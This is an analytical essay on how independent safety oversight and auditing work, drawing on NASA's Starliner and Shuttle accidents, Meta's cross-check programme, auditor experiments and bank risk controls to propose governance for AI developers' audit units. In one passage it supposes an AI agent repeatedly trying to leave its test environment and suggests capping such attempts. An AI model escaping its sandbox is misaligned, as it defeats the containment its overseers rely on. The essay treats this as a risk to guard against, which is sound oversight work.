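More than two decades later, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel still counted technical authority among NASA's biggest challenges in its report for 2025, along with workforce, acquisition and budgets. Congress set up the panel after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's announcement of the report does not explain what was wrong with technical authority. The test flight of Starliner, a spacecraft built by Boeing, shows more about how NASA handles dissent and accepts risk.

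Starliner carried two astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024. Five thrusters failed as it approached, and for a time it could not move forward. The crew docked after four of the thrusters recovered. NASA spent weeks deciding whether the astronauts should return in Starliner, and in September it brought the spacecraft back empty. The astronauts came home in March 2025 in a SpaceX capsule.

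Thrusters had failed on both earlier test flights, but NASA accepted the risk of further thruster trouble before the launch. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, an investigation published in February 2026 found that NASA accepted this risk without resolving the underlying heat problem, and mischaracterised how severe the risk was.

The investigators interviewed 66 people, from line engineers to senior managers. Some thought that enthusiasts at Boeing and in NASA's commercial crew programme, which managed the contract, were lobbying instead of analysing the data. One said that arguing the other side felt like "pushing a rock uphill". Some also felt that NASA had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Columbia's engineers had faced the same reversal. The meetings had no published agenda, so people went to all of them in case the decision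 was made at one.

Schedule pressure had built up long before the flight. In the five years before it, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date. NASA has also acknowledged that its aim of having two companies able to carry astronauts influenced engineering and operational decisions. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, has been unusually frank about these failures, which is easier for him because the decisions were made under a predecessor.

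The safety panel thought much of the confusion arose because NASA did not declare a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" while Starliner was in orbit. Panel member Charlie Precourt argued that a declaration soon after docking would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide on the crew's return. The panel's 2025 report recommends that NASA make such declarations promptly.

But the panel's view of the flight had changed. Tribou reports in *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue* that the panel's previous annual report commended NASA's handling of the mission. The panel may have learned more since then, or it may first have been judging the outcome, which was good. An independent adviser with no stake in the schedule can still miss problems inside a programme, as the panel had done before. The Rogers Commission found no sign that it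 had ever examined the design of the booster joints. In 1996 the panel concluded that a large transfer of Shuttle work to a contractor had not created unacceptable risks, but later reviewers thought the transfer had weakened NASA's safety system.

NASA eventually made the cautious choice, although dissenting was difficult. Having another company's capsule available to bring the astronauts home helped. Columbia's managers, by contrast, had told investigators that they could not have done anything about the wing anyway. People are probably more willing to hear that a vehicle is unsafe when they have an alternative. The same may be true of an AI developer that can keep an older model in service while it delays a new one.

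### Would a right to refuse have been enough?

One reading of this history is that reporting problems without the authority to act on them did not work. Reviewers repeatedly told NASA that its safety staff were not independent, but NASA did not change this. During Columbia's flight, engineers who correctly suspected foam damage could not get the shuttle photographed. If someone outside the programme had been able to order the images, the programme's schedule and its confidence that foam was harmless would have mattered much less.

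Sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) gives a reason to doubt that new powers would have been enough. She describes how damage to the O-rings came to seem normal, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. The designers had not expected any damage, but each time a Shuttle returned safely, engineers and managers became more willing to accept it. None of them had to break a rule or knowingly risk lives, because each decision looked much like the one before. The Rogers Commission describes a similar sequence, in which NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

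Columbia's foam problem fits Vaughan's account closely, but the investigation is not fully independent support for it. A history volume published by NASA (2006) credits her with helping to persuade the investigators to give the organisation's failings as much weight as the technical ones.

If Vaughan is right, an engineer with the power to refuse a waiver may sign it anyway after seeing the same damage on a dozen safe flights. NASA already had formal ways to refuse: the launch constraint, the headquarters signature and the waiver process. The Shuttle kept flying, but the people who held these powers either belonged to the organisation that wanted to fly or depended on it for information. NASA's experience up to 2003 therefore shows that a veto is weak under those conditions, and is poor evidence about an independent one.

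The two accidents also called for different remedies. Before Challenger, the safety staff had not noticed the trend in their own data, so a veto would not have helped. They needed more people, better records and a habit of comparing flights. By the time of Columbia's last flight, some engineers had noticed the danger but lacked the power to investigate it. Giving safety staff a veto without the means to analyse risks would have fixed only the lack of power seen with Columbia.

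Fixing limits in advance can make it harder for people to get used to a problem. In February 1985 Marshall predicted that the main O-ring in one type of booster joint would erode by at most 0.070 inches. On the April flight that led to the launch constraint, one eroded by 0.171 inches, and its backup eroded by eight times the maximum predicted for it. If NASA had required someone outside the programme to approve any increase in such a limit, people could still have got used to the damage, but each increase would have needed a stated reason and a named approver. An AI developer could limit how many times an agent may try to leave its test environment before experiments have to stop, and require the same outside approval to raise that limit.

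The Navy's reactor programme had safety habits as well as independent authority. It recorded the reason for every technical requirement and encouraged minority opinions, and its director served for at least eight years. Since 1996 it had also taught more than 5,000 people about the Challenger accident, while NASA had no comparable programme for teaching new engineers about its own accidents. Because the Navy had both the authority and the habits, we cannot tell from its record which mattered more.

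### Separate funding as a design choice

If an AI developer copied NASA's arrangement, each product team would buy as many days of evaluation or review as it wanted. This discourages teams from asking for work they don't need, but it also lets a team under pressure reduce the scrutiny it gets. The company could instead charge every product team a fixed share of its budget and let the head of safety allocate the time. No single team could then punish an evaluator by buying less of its time, though the total would still shrink in a bad year for the company's products. Alternatively, the board could approve a separate budget for safety checks, as the Institute of Internal Auditors requires for an audit unit.

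Funding safety staff separately does not guarantee that they have enough money. In 1986, the Chief Engineer's staff at headquarters were outside the Shuttle programme but had almost no time to spend on it. A board should therefore ask how many days of checking each product will receive and who can reduce that number. Accident investigations are weak evidence on how payment changes what people report, and controlled experiments with auditors can test this more directly.

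The General Accounting Office found in 1990 that NASA had concentrated on creating an independent office at headquarters, while the safety staff who worked closest to the hardware still depended on the programmes for most of their funds. An AI developer would repeat this mistake if it protected its audit unit's budget but its evaluators had to charge product teams for their time. The auditors could report freely, but they would learn about most problems from evaluators who risked losing funding if they displeased those teams.

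## Meta's cross-check programme: an internal review that found unequal enforcement

In 2019 an internal review at Facebook, now Meta, found that the company enforced its rules on posts less strictly for prominent users. Unlike NASA's safety staff, who had never assembled their own figures on O-ring damage, Facebook's reviewers recognised the favouritism and described it bluntly. The public did not learn of it until 2021, and Meta did not answer the main outside recommendations until 2023. A company's own staff can evidently detect uneven enforcement, but correcting it may take years.

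Much of the favouritism involved cross-check, a programme that gave some users' posts extra review before the company removed them.

### Two routes for a flagged post

Suppose a shop assistant and a famous singer post the same photo, and Meta's software flags both posts as breaking the rules. Meta normally deletes the shop assistant's post or covers it with a warning screen. The shop assistant may also get a strike, and enough strikes lead to a ban on posting or the loss of the account.

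If the singer is on a cross-check list, the photo stays up while other people look at it. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds to review its moderation decisions independently, examined this process at length. In the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published on 6 December 2022, a listed user's post can go through five reviews:

1. Software or a human reviewer flags the post.
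2. A regional team that knows the language and the country checks it.
3. The Early Response Team, which has more expertise in the rules, checks it again and can order its removal.
4. That team may consult policy specialists, lawyers, public relations staff and lobbyists.
5. In rare cases, the company's global leadership decides.

If any reviewer finds that the post is within the rules, the process ends and the post stays up. If each reviewer independently misjudged one post in ten, the regional team and the Early Response Team would both wrongly reject a listed user's permitted post only once in 100 cases. But a post that broke the rules would have a 19% chance of surviving those two reviews and a 34% chance of surviving all four extra reviews.

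The written rules were the same for everyone, but listed users also had better access to exceptions. Only specialised teams such as the Early Response Team could allow a rule-breaking post to stay up on the grounds that it was newsworthy or did not conflict with the purpose of the rules. Such teams reviewed about 0.01% of flagged posts through cross-check, but they always reviewed a listed user's post before Meta removed it.

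Since early 2022, an algorithm has also been able to select any user's post for a second review. Reviewers had to handle listed users' posts first, and if they did not reach a selected post within two to four days, Meta removed it. When they did review selected posts, they found that 70% to 80% were within the rules.

Some accounts had outright exemptions, which Meta calls "technical corrections". In 2022 these blocked about a thousand enforcement actions a day, mainly for spam and impersonation. Meta admitted that different teams had previously granted separate exemptions to the same accounts, so some accounts escaped many rules without anyone deciding that they should. An AI developer could make the same mistake if its security staff excused a team from monitoring and its evaluators excused the same team from a test. An auditor should therefore sort exceptions by the team that received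 them as well as by rule.

### Why Meta wanted extra reviews

Meta used cross-check to avoid serious mistakes in enforcing its rules. It was making about 100 million enforcement attempts on posts a day, and the Oversight Board calculated that even 99% accuracy would mean a million daily errors. In *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021), Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, gives the example of journalists reporting from conflict zones, whose posts can look like support for the violence they describe.

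Many of the first decisions were wrong by Meta's own standards. Later reviewers cleared between 30% and 90% of the listed users' posts they examined, depending on the period. But Meta gave the Board no evidence that it checked whether the final decisions were correct, so some of the cleared posts may have broken the rules.

Meta can legitimately treat users differently, since wrongly deleting a health ministry's flood warning does more harm than wrongly deleting a holiday photo. The problem was that its criteria for protecting users included advertising spending and how senior an executive would have to deal with the complaint after a mistake. Meta gave its "extremely high severity" label to accounts whose complaints might reach the chief executive. A celebrity with contacts at Meta could therefore outrank a human rights activist with none. The Board concluded that the programme served business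 interests more directly than human rights.

### What the 2019 reviewers concluded

The reviewers examined "whitelisting", Facebook's practice of shielding selected users from enforcement. The Wall Street Journal reported their conclusions on 13 September 2021, using documents from former employee Frances Haugen. According to Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* (2022), the reviewers found that favouritism was widespread and "not publicly defensible". They wrote, "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly." The Week's *Facebook reportedly has a 'secret elite' of users* (2021) reports that they also warned of legal and compliance risks to the company and harm to its users.

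The Journal also reported that most of the content that cross-check flagged received no further review. The programme was meant to delay enforcement, but in practice it prevented enforcement against those posts.

Daily Sabah's summary of the Journal's report says cross-check shielded millions of users. Facebook's *Policy Advisory Opinion Request* (2021) gives a much lower figure of about 550,000 users and other entities, such as pages and groups, on 1 October 2021. The two numbers may not measure the same thing, because the company had been redesigning the programme and its figure covers only those listed for guaranteed extra review.

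Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, responded to the Journal's report: "There aren't two systems of justice; it's an attempted safeguard against mistakes." This fairly describes the programme's purpose, but the reviewers had criticised how it worked.

### Detection, disclosure and correction

The company detected the problem in 2019, but it is less clear when the people who could fix it heard about the review. The document was marked as privileged communication with lawyers, which suggests the legal department was involved. In September 2020 the company restricted who could add accounts to the lists, so someone with authority over cross-check presumably knew by then that the lists needed tighter control.

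Facebook told the Board about cross-check in 2021, and only when the Board asked whether Donald Trump's account had received special treatment. After the Journal's report, the company briefed the Board on 22 September and formally requested its advice six days later. The Board complained that the staff responsible had not been fully forthcoming. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, but it can only make recommendations on a programme like cross-check, so the power to correct the problem stayed with Facebook's executives.

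In October 2021 the company promised to give the Oversight Board documents related to its request, except those covered by legal privilege. That exception could have allowed it to withhold the 2019 review, which newspapers had already quoted. A board of directors that sets up an audit unit should make sure it can see all the unit's findings, including those marked as privileged.

The company corrected the programme in stages. Most employees could add an account to the lists until September 2020. Until May 2021, some users had 12 to 48 hours to delete an offending post themselves and avoid a strike. Facebook ended this arrangement because of "equity and legitimacy concerns". In 2022 Meta set general criteria for joining and leaving the lists and made most listings expire after a year. It answered the Board's recommendations on 3 March 2023, about four years after the review.

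An audit unit could record three dates for every finding: when it found the problem, when it told someone who could order a repair, and when a retest showed that the repair worked. For Meta, only the year of the first date is public, and a promise made in 2023 does not show that a repair worked.

### What the Oversight Board could find out

The Board asked Meta 74 questions. Meta answered 58 fully and 11 partly, and left five unanswered. It also refused to share the list of protected accounts, citing users' privacy. Nearly five months after the first request, it supplied limited data, such as each account's country and language and whether Meta considered it a partner. For a quarter of the listed Instagram accounts, the Board learned little more than that they existed. The Board could not check whether journalists in a given country had the same protection as the officials they wrote about.

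Meta aimed for the regional team to review a post within 12 to 120 hours, depending on how serious the suspected violation was. A final decision took more than five days on average, but about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. Since posts get most of their views while they are new, removing one after 12 days does little to limit how many people see it.

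Meta said the posts that waited longest were those it considered less serious. But when the Brazilian footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent, the video stayed up for more than a day and received 56 million views. Meta blamed a backlog. It eventually told the Board that it had removed the content but had not disabled his account, which was the normal penalty. It later announced a deal for Neymar to stream games on Facebook. The deal does not prove that his commercial value influenced the penalty, but an auditor would want to know who chose the penalty and why.

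One case cannot show how often listed users escaped penalties. The Board asked Meta to compare listed users with other users, and Meta replied that it had no statistically significant data and knew of no research. Meta had many enforcement decisions to study, and its reviewers had reported three years earlier that some users faced no consequences. If nobody regularly measured the gap in enforcement after that report, executives could not have known whether it was closing.

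### Which recommendations Meta accepted

The Board made 32 recommendations. Meta promised to implement 11 fully and 15 partly, said it was assessing whether one was feasible, and rejected five. Some of the most relevant to an audit unit were:

| Recommendation | Meta's answer | Reason or commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once on posts that may be severe violations | Accepted | Said it already removed some extremely serious posts during review |
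| Stop running the programme with a backlog | Accepted | Promised to clear the existing backlog |
| Have several teams search for unintended exemptions | Accepted | Promised regular audits and a public report |
| Require at least two people to add an account to a list | Accepted in part | Offered yearly audits and quality checks, because a second person would cost too much staff time |
| Remove accounts that repeatedly break the rules from the lists | Accepted in part | Would audit them sooner, but would not remove them for violations alone |
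| Publicly mark certain protected accounts, including politicians and business partners | Rejected | Feared that marked accounts would become targets |
| Publish how many views violating posts received during review | Rejected | Already published figures on violations across its platforms |

Meta was more willing to speed up reviews and add internal checks than to let outsiders see who benefited and how much harm the delays caused. Its security objection to marking accounts has some merit, because a hacker would value an account whose posts stay up during review. That objection does not apply to publishing the total number of views, which would not identify anyone. Platform-wide figures cannot show how much of the harm came from cross-check.

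According to Meta's answers, the operations department, which is separate from the company's lobbyists, decided who was eligible for the lists in three of the six categories. The legal and partnerships teams decided the other three because of their specialised knowledge. Staff who manage relations with business partners may therefore have helped choose which partners got protection. Meta pointed out that its teams have separate reporting lines but all ultimately answer to the same leadership.

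The Board called internal audits a step in the right direction but insufficient without outside oversight. Meta has since promised both for its AI models under the White House Accord. In April 2024, Meta renamed the list-based part of cross-check "Secondary Sensitive Entity Review".

### Leniency towards large advertisers

Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads*, published on 6 November 2025, raised a similar question about how Meta treats advertisers. It draws on internal documents from 2021 to 2025. According to one, Meta would block a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud. According to others, some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being shut down.

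Like the violations in university laboratories, those numbers mean little without a measure of activity, in this case how many advertisements each account ran, so they may not show the favouritism they suggest. Flags and strikes may not be equivalent either. But a large advertiser can defraud far more people before anyone stops it, which is a reason to act sooner. An auditor would therefore also need to know how many people saw the advertisements and how long Meta took to act.

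The documents also suggest how leniency could arise without anyone ordering it. In the first half of 2025, the team vetting suspicious advertisers was not supposed to cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million, including money lost by mistakenly blocking honest advertisers. Blocking one big account could use up as much of that limit as blocking thousands of small ones. Four fraudulent campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had been bringing in $67 million a month, so losing them for two months would have used up almost the whole limit. Stone said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and the removal of those campaigns may support him.

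A follow-up in December 2025 covered advertisers in China. Fortune (2025) describes documents in which enforcement staff proposed shutting down fraudulent accounts and Meta sought assurance that its growth teams would not object "given the revenue impact". If the growth teams could block such proposals, the enforcement staff were much like an audit unit without line authority.

One employee wrote a weekly internal report naming the advertiser with the most user complaints the "Scammiest Scammer", and colleagues praised the idea. Reuters checked five accounts from one of these reports and found two still active more than six months later. Meta removed the two accounts after Reuters asked about them.

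Meta says the documents give a selective and distorted picture. Stone told Reuters that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. On 31 December, Carrier Management (2025) reported his statement that user reports of scams had halved in the past year. The decline may reflect real progress, but user reports are an unreliable measure because people who get no response may stop reporting. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports about scam messages. A fall in total reports also does not show whether large and small advertisers now face the same rules.

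Outside pressure on Meta has grown since the reports. Communicate Online's *Meta Devised ‘Playbook’ to Delay Action Against Scam Ads, Reuters Report Reveals* mentions that US senators have called for an investigation and that the US Virgin Islands has sued Meta, accusing it of profiting from scams. Meta denies the accusation.

### How much carries over to AI developers

Yoshino and Lemos (2026), two members of the Oversight Board, recommend in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that independent bodies judge specific decisions by standards the company cannot change for convenience, and publish their reasons. They say the members of these bodies should have fixed terms and funding that the company cannot withdraw. They consider Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust a real innovation, but criticise its secrecy and its trustees' one-year terms.

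They have an interest in the model they recommend. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of its more than 300 recommendations in whole or in part. Their minimum requirements also leave out a right to see internal records. The Board was independent enough to criticise Meta over cross-check, but it could not make Meta show it the cross-check list. An outside body judging an AI developer would need that right at least as much, because exceptions to safety tests, unlike celebrities' posts, are not visible to the public.

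The comparison with AI developers is limited mainly by the number of decisions. Meta makes millions of logged decisions about posts each day, many of them similar enough to compare. An AI developer may make only a few major decisions about models in a year, and no two models carry quite the same risk. An audit unit therefore cannot use statistics to determine whether it was unfair to delay one launch and allow another.

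The closest equivalents to Meta's logs are records of more frequent decisions, such as dismissing monitoring alerts or classifying changes to a model as minor. Auditors could check these records to see whether rules were applied unevenly.

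## What changes when auditors report to, or are paid by, someone else

The Columbia investigators thought NASA's safety staff lacked independence partly because the programmes they checked paid them. The Institute of Internal Auditors wants heads of audit to answer to the board for a similar reason. Both assume that auditors will be franker if the people they check do not control their jobs and pay. A large field experiment strongly supports this assumption about pay. The evidence on reporting lines is mixed, and the result of one experiment was the opposite of what the profession expected.

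### Softer ratings for the audit committee

*Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010) describes an experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors. It compared how they rated fraud risk when reporting to management and when reporting to the audit committee, the group of directors that oversees auditing. Until then, the benefits of reporting to the committee had been widely assumed but hardly tested.

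The auditors rated risk lower when they reported to the committee. Survey answers suggested that this was because they saw more personal threat in telling the committee about a high risk than in telling management. Norman and colleagues conclude that the committee itself can threaten auditors' independence.

A manager who is told by an auditor that the risk of fraud is high may simply tighten a control. If the auditor tells the directors instead, they may question the chief executive, hire outside lawyers or ask why the auditors had not noticed sooner. The auditor then has to go back to working with executives who have been put under pressure by the warning.

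The experiment does not establish that the lower ratings were wrong. Auditors might exaggerate risks when reporting to managers to get them to act, which would make the ratings given to the committee more accurate. But the auditors who felt more threatened were the ones who lowered their ratings, which looks more like self-protection than accuracy.

Norman and colleagues also tested whether it helped to have auditors judge the components of fraud risk separately. This did not bring the expected benefits, so a more detailed form would probably not solve the problem.

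An auditor might tell the head of research that they rate a test environment's isolation as high risk, then call it moderate in the board paper. The directors would then know less than the manager they are supposed to oversee. The audit unit could prevent this by recording its rating before anyone drafts a report and sending the same rating to both. An auditor might still soften the rating for everyone, knowing the directors will see it, so the committee also needs to make high ratings feel routine. Auditors have less to fear if the committee discusses several high ratings every quarter and has never punished anyone for one that proved too cautious.

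### Auditors who expect to become managers

Some companies use internal audit to train promising staff, who spend a year or two there before moving into management. This can attract able people who would not want a career in auditing. It also means auditors may soon work for the managers they are checking.

Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018) studied this practice and the reporting line together in *An experimental investigation of the interaction effect of management training ground*. They gave 79 experienced internal auditors from the gaming industry a case in which management and the audit committee had different preferences about a large investment. The auditors rated the business risks and recommended for or against the investment.

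The reporting line made no significant difference to the risk ratings unless internal audit was a training ground, which gave auditors something to gain from pleasing executives. In that case, auditors who reported to senior management rated the risks more in line with management's wishes than those who reported to the committee.

The recommendations followed a different pattern. Auditors in a training ground gave recommendations closer to what management wanted. Auditors also gave more favourable recommendations to the committee than to management, which Hoos and colleagues had not expected. Norman and colleagues found a similar result.

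A sample of 79 is small for four combinations of career path and reporting line, and the auditors were advising on an investment rather than checking whether people followed a rule. Even so, the two experiments together suggest that reporting to the board is not enough by itself to make auditors frank.

Hoos and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Rose, Rose and Norman, which varied how much control the board had over auditors' promotion to senior management. Auditors were less objective when they expected to become managers, and giving the audit committee more power also made them less objective. An auditor whose promotion depends on the directors may try to guess what they want to hear.

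The prospect of promotion may affect whether auditors report fraud. In *Can Using the Internal Audit Function as a Training Ground for Management* (Eller, 2014), internal auditors considered a fraud worth either 1% or 30% of a company's net income. They were less likely to report it to their superior when the company was grooming them for management, whatever the size of the fraud. They regarded the larger fraud as more serious, but those being groomed felt no more urgency about reporting it than about reporting the smaller one.

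The auditors firmly believed that reporting fraud was their duty, whether or not they were in line for promotion. Eller therefore thinks economic incentives explain the result better than self-deception does. That explanation is incomplete, because the auditors in a training ground did not see reporting a large fraud as more damaging to themselves. They may not have wanted to admit that it was, or something else may have kept them from reporting it.

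Eller quotes Richard Chambers, then president of the Institute of Internal Auditors, on the example of an auditor on a temporary posting who has critical findings about the business unit he has just audited and most wants to join. An engineer on loan to an AI developer's audit unit could easily be in the same position with the flagship model team. If the engineer reports problems in every team except that one, the audits will seem to show that the company's most popular team is also its safest.

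### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor measures pollution on three visits and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

The rules barred an audit firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, limited each audit team to 15 factories a year, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Despite these safeguards, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the scheme, would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the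 measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 factories. They picked about half at random and changed four things for them over two years:

- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit
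- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks
- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also remeasured pollution at a sample of factories that still chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues could then compare auditors' reports under each arrangement with the engineers' measurements.

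| Measure | Factory chose and paid the auditor | Reformed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings of the same pollutant that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of readings within the limit in auditors' reports, compared with engineers' (all pollutants) | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |
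| Average understatement of pollution by auditors | 0.30 standard deviations | About 0.09 standard deviations |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59% did. For a common measure of organic waste in water, one standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre and the legal limit was 30, so an understatement of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 60 milligrams per litre, or twice the limit.

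Readings can cluster just below a limit even if nobody cheats. A factory might clean up only as much as the law requires, or the regulator might have set a limit that most factories could barely meet. The engineers' measurements were spread widely on either side of the limit, which ruled out both explanations. A board that saw a series of cyber evaluations end just short of a safety threshold would need a similar check before accusing anyone.

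Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. Their reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit at the reformed factories than at the others. The same firms, with the same owners and training, audited both groups, so the difference cannot simply mean that more honest firms joined the scheme. When the comparison takes account of the engineers' readings, the sample is much smaller and the difference is no longer statistically significant (p = .12).

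The auditors applied the same legal limits unevenly. A given audit firm was more likely to find a factory within the limits if the factory was its customer.

About six months after the last audit visits, factories in the reformed group were also polluting less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and among the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, probably because those factories started so far above it.

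Better reports had this effect because the regulator was willing to act on them. The auditors themselves could not order a factory to do anything. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one factory in ten, and it kept its harshest penalties for the most serious violations. Equally accurate reports might change nothing at an AI developer whose executives never delay a launch.

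### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because every factory in the reformed group got all of them. To find out whether random assignment was enough by itself, Duflo and colleagues would have needed a group of factories with only that change, and further groups for the other changes. They did not have enough factories for that.

They also doubted that every part could work alone. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would want a reputation for leniency, even if someone might repeat their measurements. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for laboratory tests. A higher fee without checking could simply increase the profits of auditors who made up the numbers.

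Some evidence exists on individual parts of the reform, but it is weaker than the main result. Bonuses for accuracy began only in the second year. The readings that auditors reported at reformed factories then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group, interrupting a steady decline as the factories cleaned up. The timing suggests that the bonuses made auditors more accurate, though something else might have changed at the same time.

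The rechecks may also have had their own effect. When the engineers began visiting factories that still paid their own auditors, audit firms that had recently been rechecked there became more accurate, probably because they realised that any factory could now be rechecked. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires by Di Tella and Schargrodsky, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. Paying people well and checking their work seem to reinforce each other.

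An AI developer could not count on the same result as the Gujarat reform if it only moved its audit unit's budget to the board. That would change who pays the auditors, but their work would still go unchecked.

The Gujarat experiment is also hard to apply to internal auditors because the auditors it studied were outsiders. They competed for customers, and a strict auditor could lose a factory's business to a lenient one. An internal auditor has one employer and worries about promotion, dismissal and getting on with colleagues. Nobody can assign employees at random to different companies, either. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the external auditors that companies promised in the White House Accord. If each developer picks and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will be much like the one that failed in Gujarat.

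Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang comparing two teams within one credit rating agency. One team rated complex debt products and had business to win, while the other monitored the ratings afterwards. The monitoring team's judgements were more accurate, and the gap between the teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Closeness to customers seems to have affected the teams' conclusions, but their tasks also differed, so it may not be the whole explanation.

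### Do companies with stronger checks behave better?

Researchers have also compared companies without intervening in them. Ege (2015) combined several measures of internal audit quality and found that companies with better internal audit were less likely to have management misconduct, even after allowing for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the external auditor. An earlier summary of the work, *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (2013), gives fraudulent financial reporting, bribery and misleading disclosure as examples of misconduct.

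A combined score has much the same drawback as the four-part reform in Gujarat, because researchers cannot tell from it which component matters most. A company could score well because its auditors are skilled, well funded or independent. Researchers can also count only misconduct that comes to light.

Banks offer more detail. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012), the authors studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which owned 78% of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They built a yearly index of the strength of each bank's risk management from six facts:

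- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether they were among the five best-paid executives
- how their pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

Ellul and Yerramilli measured a bank's risk by the average fall in its shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. For the typical bank and year, this was 4.7%. Banks with a higher index before the financial crisis had smaller losses of this kind in 2007 and 2008, fewer bad loans and better profits. From 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year was also followed by lower risk the next year, even when the researchers compared each bank with itself over time.

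These results concern risk managers, who belong to the second line in the three lines model, so the results apply to an audit unit only by analogy. The index measures the risk officer's rank and pay but not whom the officer reports to, so it is better evidence for giving whoever does the checking some standing in the company than for any particular reporting line.

A more basic problem is that companies choose how strong their checks are. Suppose one AI developer has cautious founders who delay risky launches and hire a respected head of audit, while another's founders do neither. The first company will probably have fewer accidents, but it might have had just as few without the auditor. If the second company hired the same person but kept launching as before, it might gain very little.

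The bias can also run the other way. A bank that plans to take big risks has more reason to invest in controlling them. Strong checks would then be most common at the riskiest companies, and a simple comparison between companies would make the checks look less useful than they are.

Ellul and Yerramilli looked for signs of each pattern in banks' behaviour after the 1998 Russian financial crisis. If banks matched their controls to their risks, those with the worst losses should have strengthened their controls the most. They did not, and their controls remained weaker than other banks' from 1999 to 2009. This fits the idea that some banks have a cautious culture and others do not, which makes it harder to credit the risk officers with the good results.

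Further statistical tests suggested that a change in a bank's appetite for risk could not explain the whole relationship. The authors nevertheless think both explanations matter in practice and are very hard to separate. Hiring a senior risk officer probably produces part of the benefit, but a board should not expect it to produce all of it.

Companies can also appoint risk managers before they change how they behave. In 1994, 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer, and by 2008, during the worst financial crisis for decades, all of them did. Ellul and Yerramilli take seriously the possibility that some banks appoint risk managers to satisfy supervisors while traders and executives keep the real power. The AI developers that signed the Accord could likewise give their internal teams little real power.

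### Budget, appointment, dismissal, rotation and rechecking

The amount auditors are paid matters as well as who pays them. In Gujarat, the price of an audit was too low to cover the laboratory tests, which suggested that auditors were skipping some of them. A board can check whether its own audit budget covers the planned work. It should also set that budget before it knows which teams will be audited.

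Auditors' pay needs as much attention as the unit's budget. According to research that Eller reviews, most internal auditors in the United States are eligible for bonuses or share schemes that depend on the company's performance. An auditor at an AI developer who holds a lot of its stock could lose money by reporting a problem that delays a major model. A higher salary with less stock would reduce that conflict. The company should not replace the stock with a bonus for each finding, because that would encourage auditors to report trivial ones.

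No team should choose its own auditor. A developer with four auditors and eight product teams could assign them at random each year, which is about as close as one company can come to the Gujarat design. An auditor who knows little about biology might be assigned to the team working on biological safeguards, so the unit could choose at random only among auditors with the right skills, or lend the auditor a specialist. A body other than management could choose outside assessors from a list of qualified organisations and pay them from a fund that every developer contributes to.

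Rules on dismissal are harder to design. The factories in the experiment could not replace an auditor they disliked, and an internal auditor needs similar protection. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how quickly trust can suffer without it. The usual solution is to give the board a say in dismissals, but the experiments on reporting lines suggest that auditors may then become wary of the board. A fixed term of perhaps five years, with dismissal only for stated reasons, would give executives and directors less power to threaten an auditor. Eller also describes an experiment by Xu and Ziegenfuss in which 185 internal auditors were more likely to report fraud when the company offered whistleblowers cash rewards or long-term contracts.

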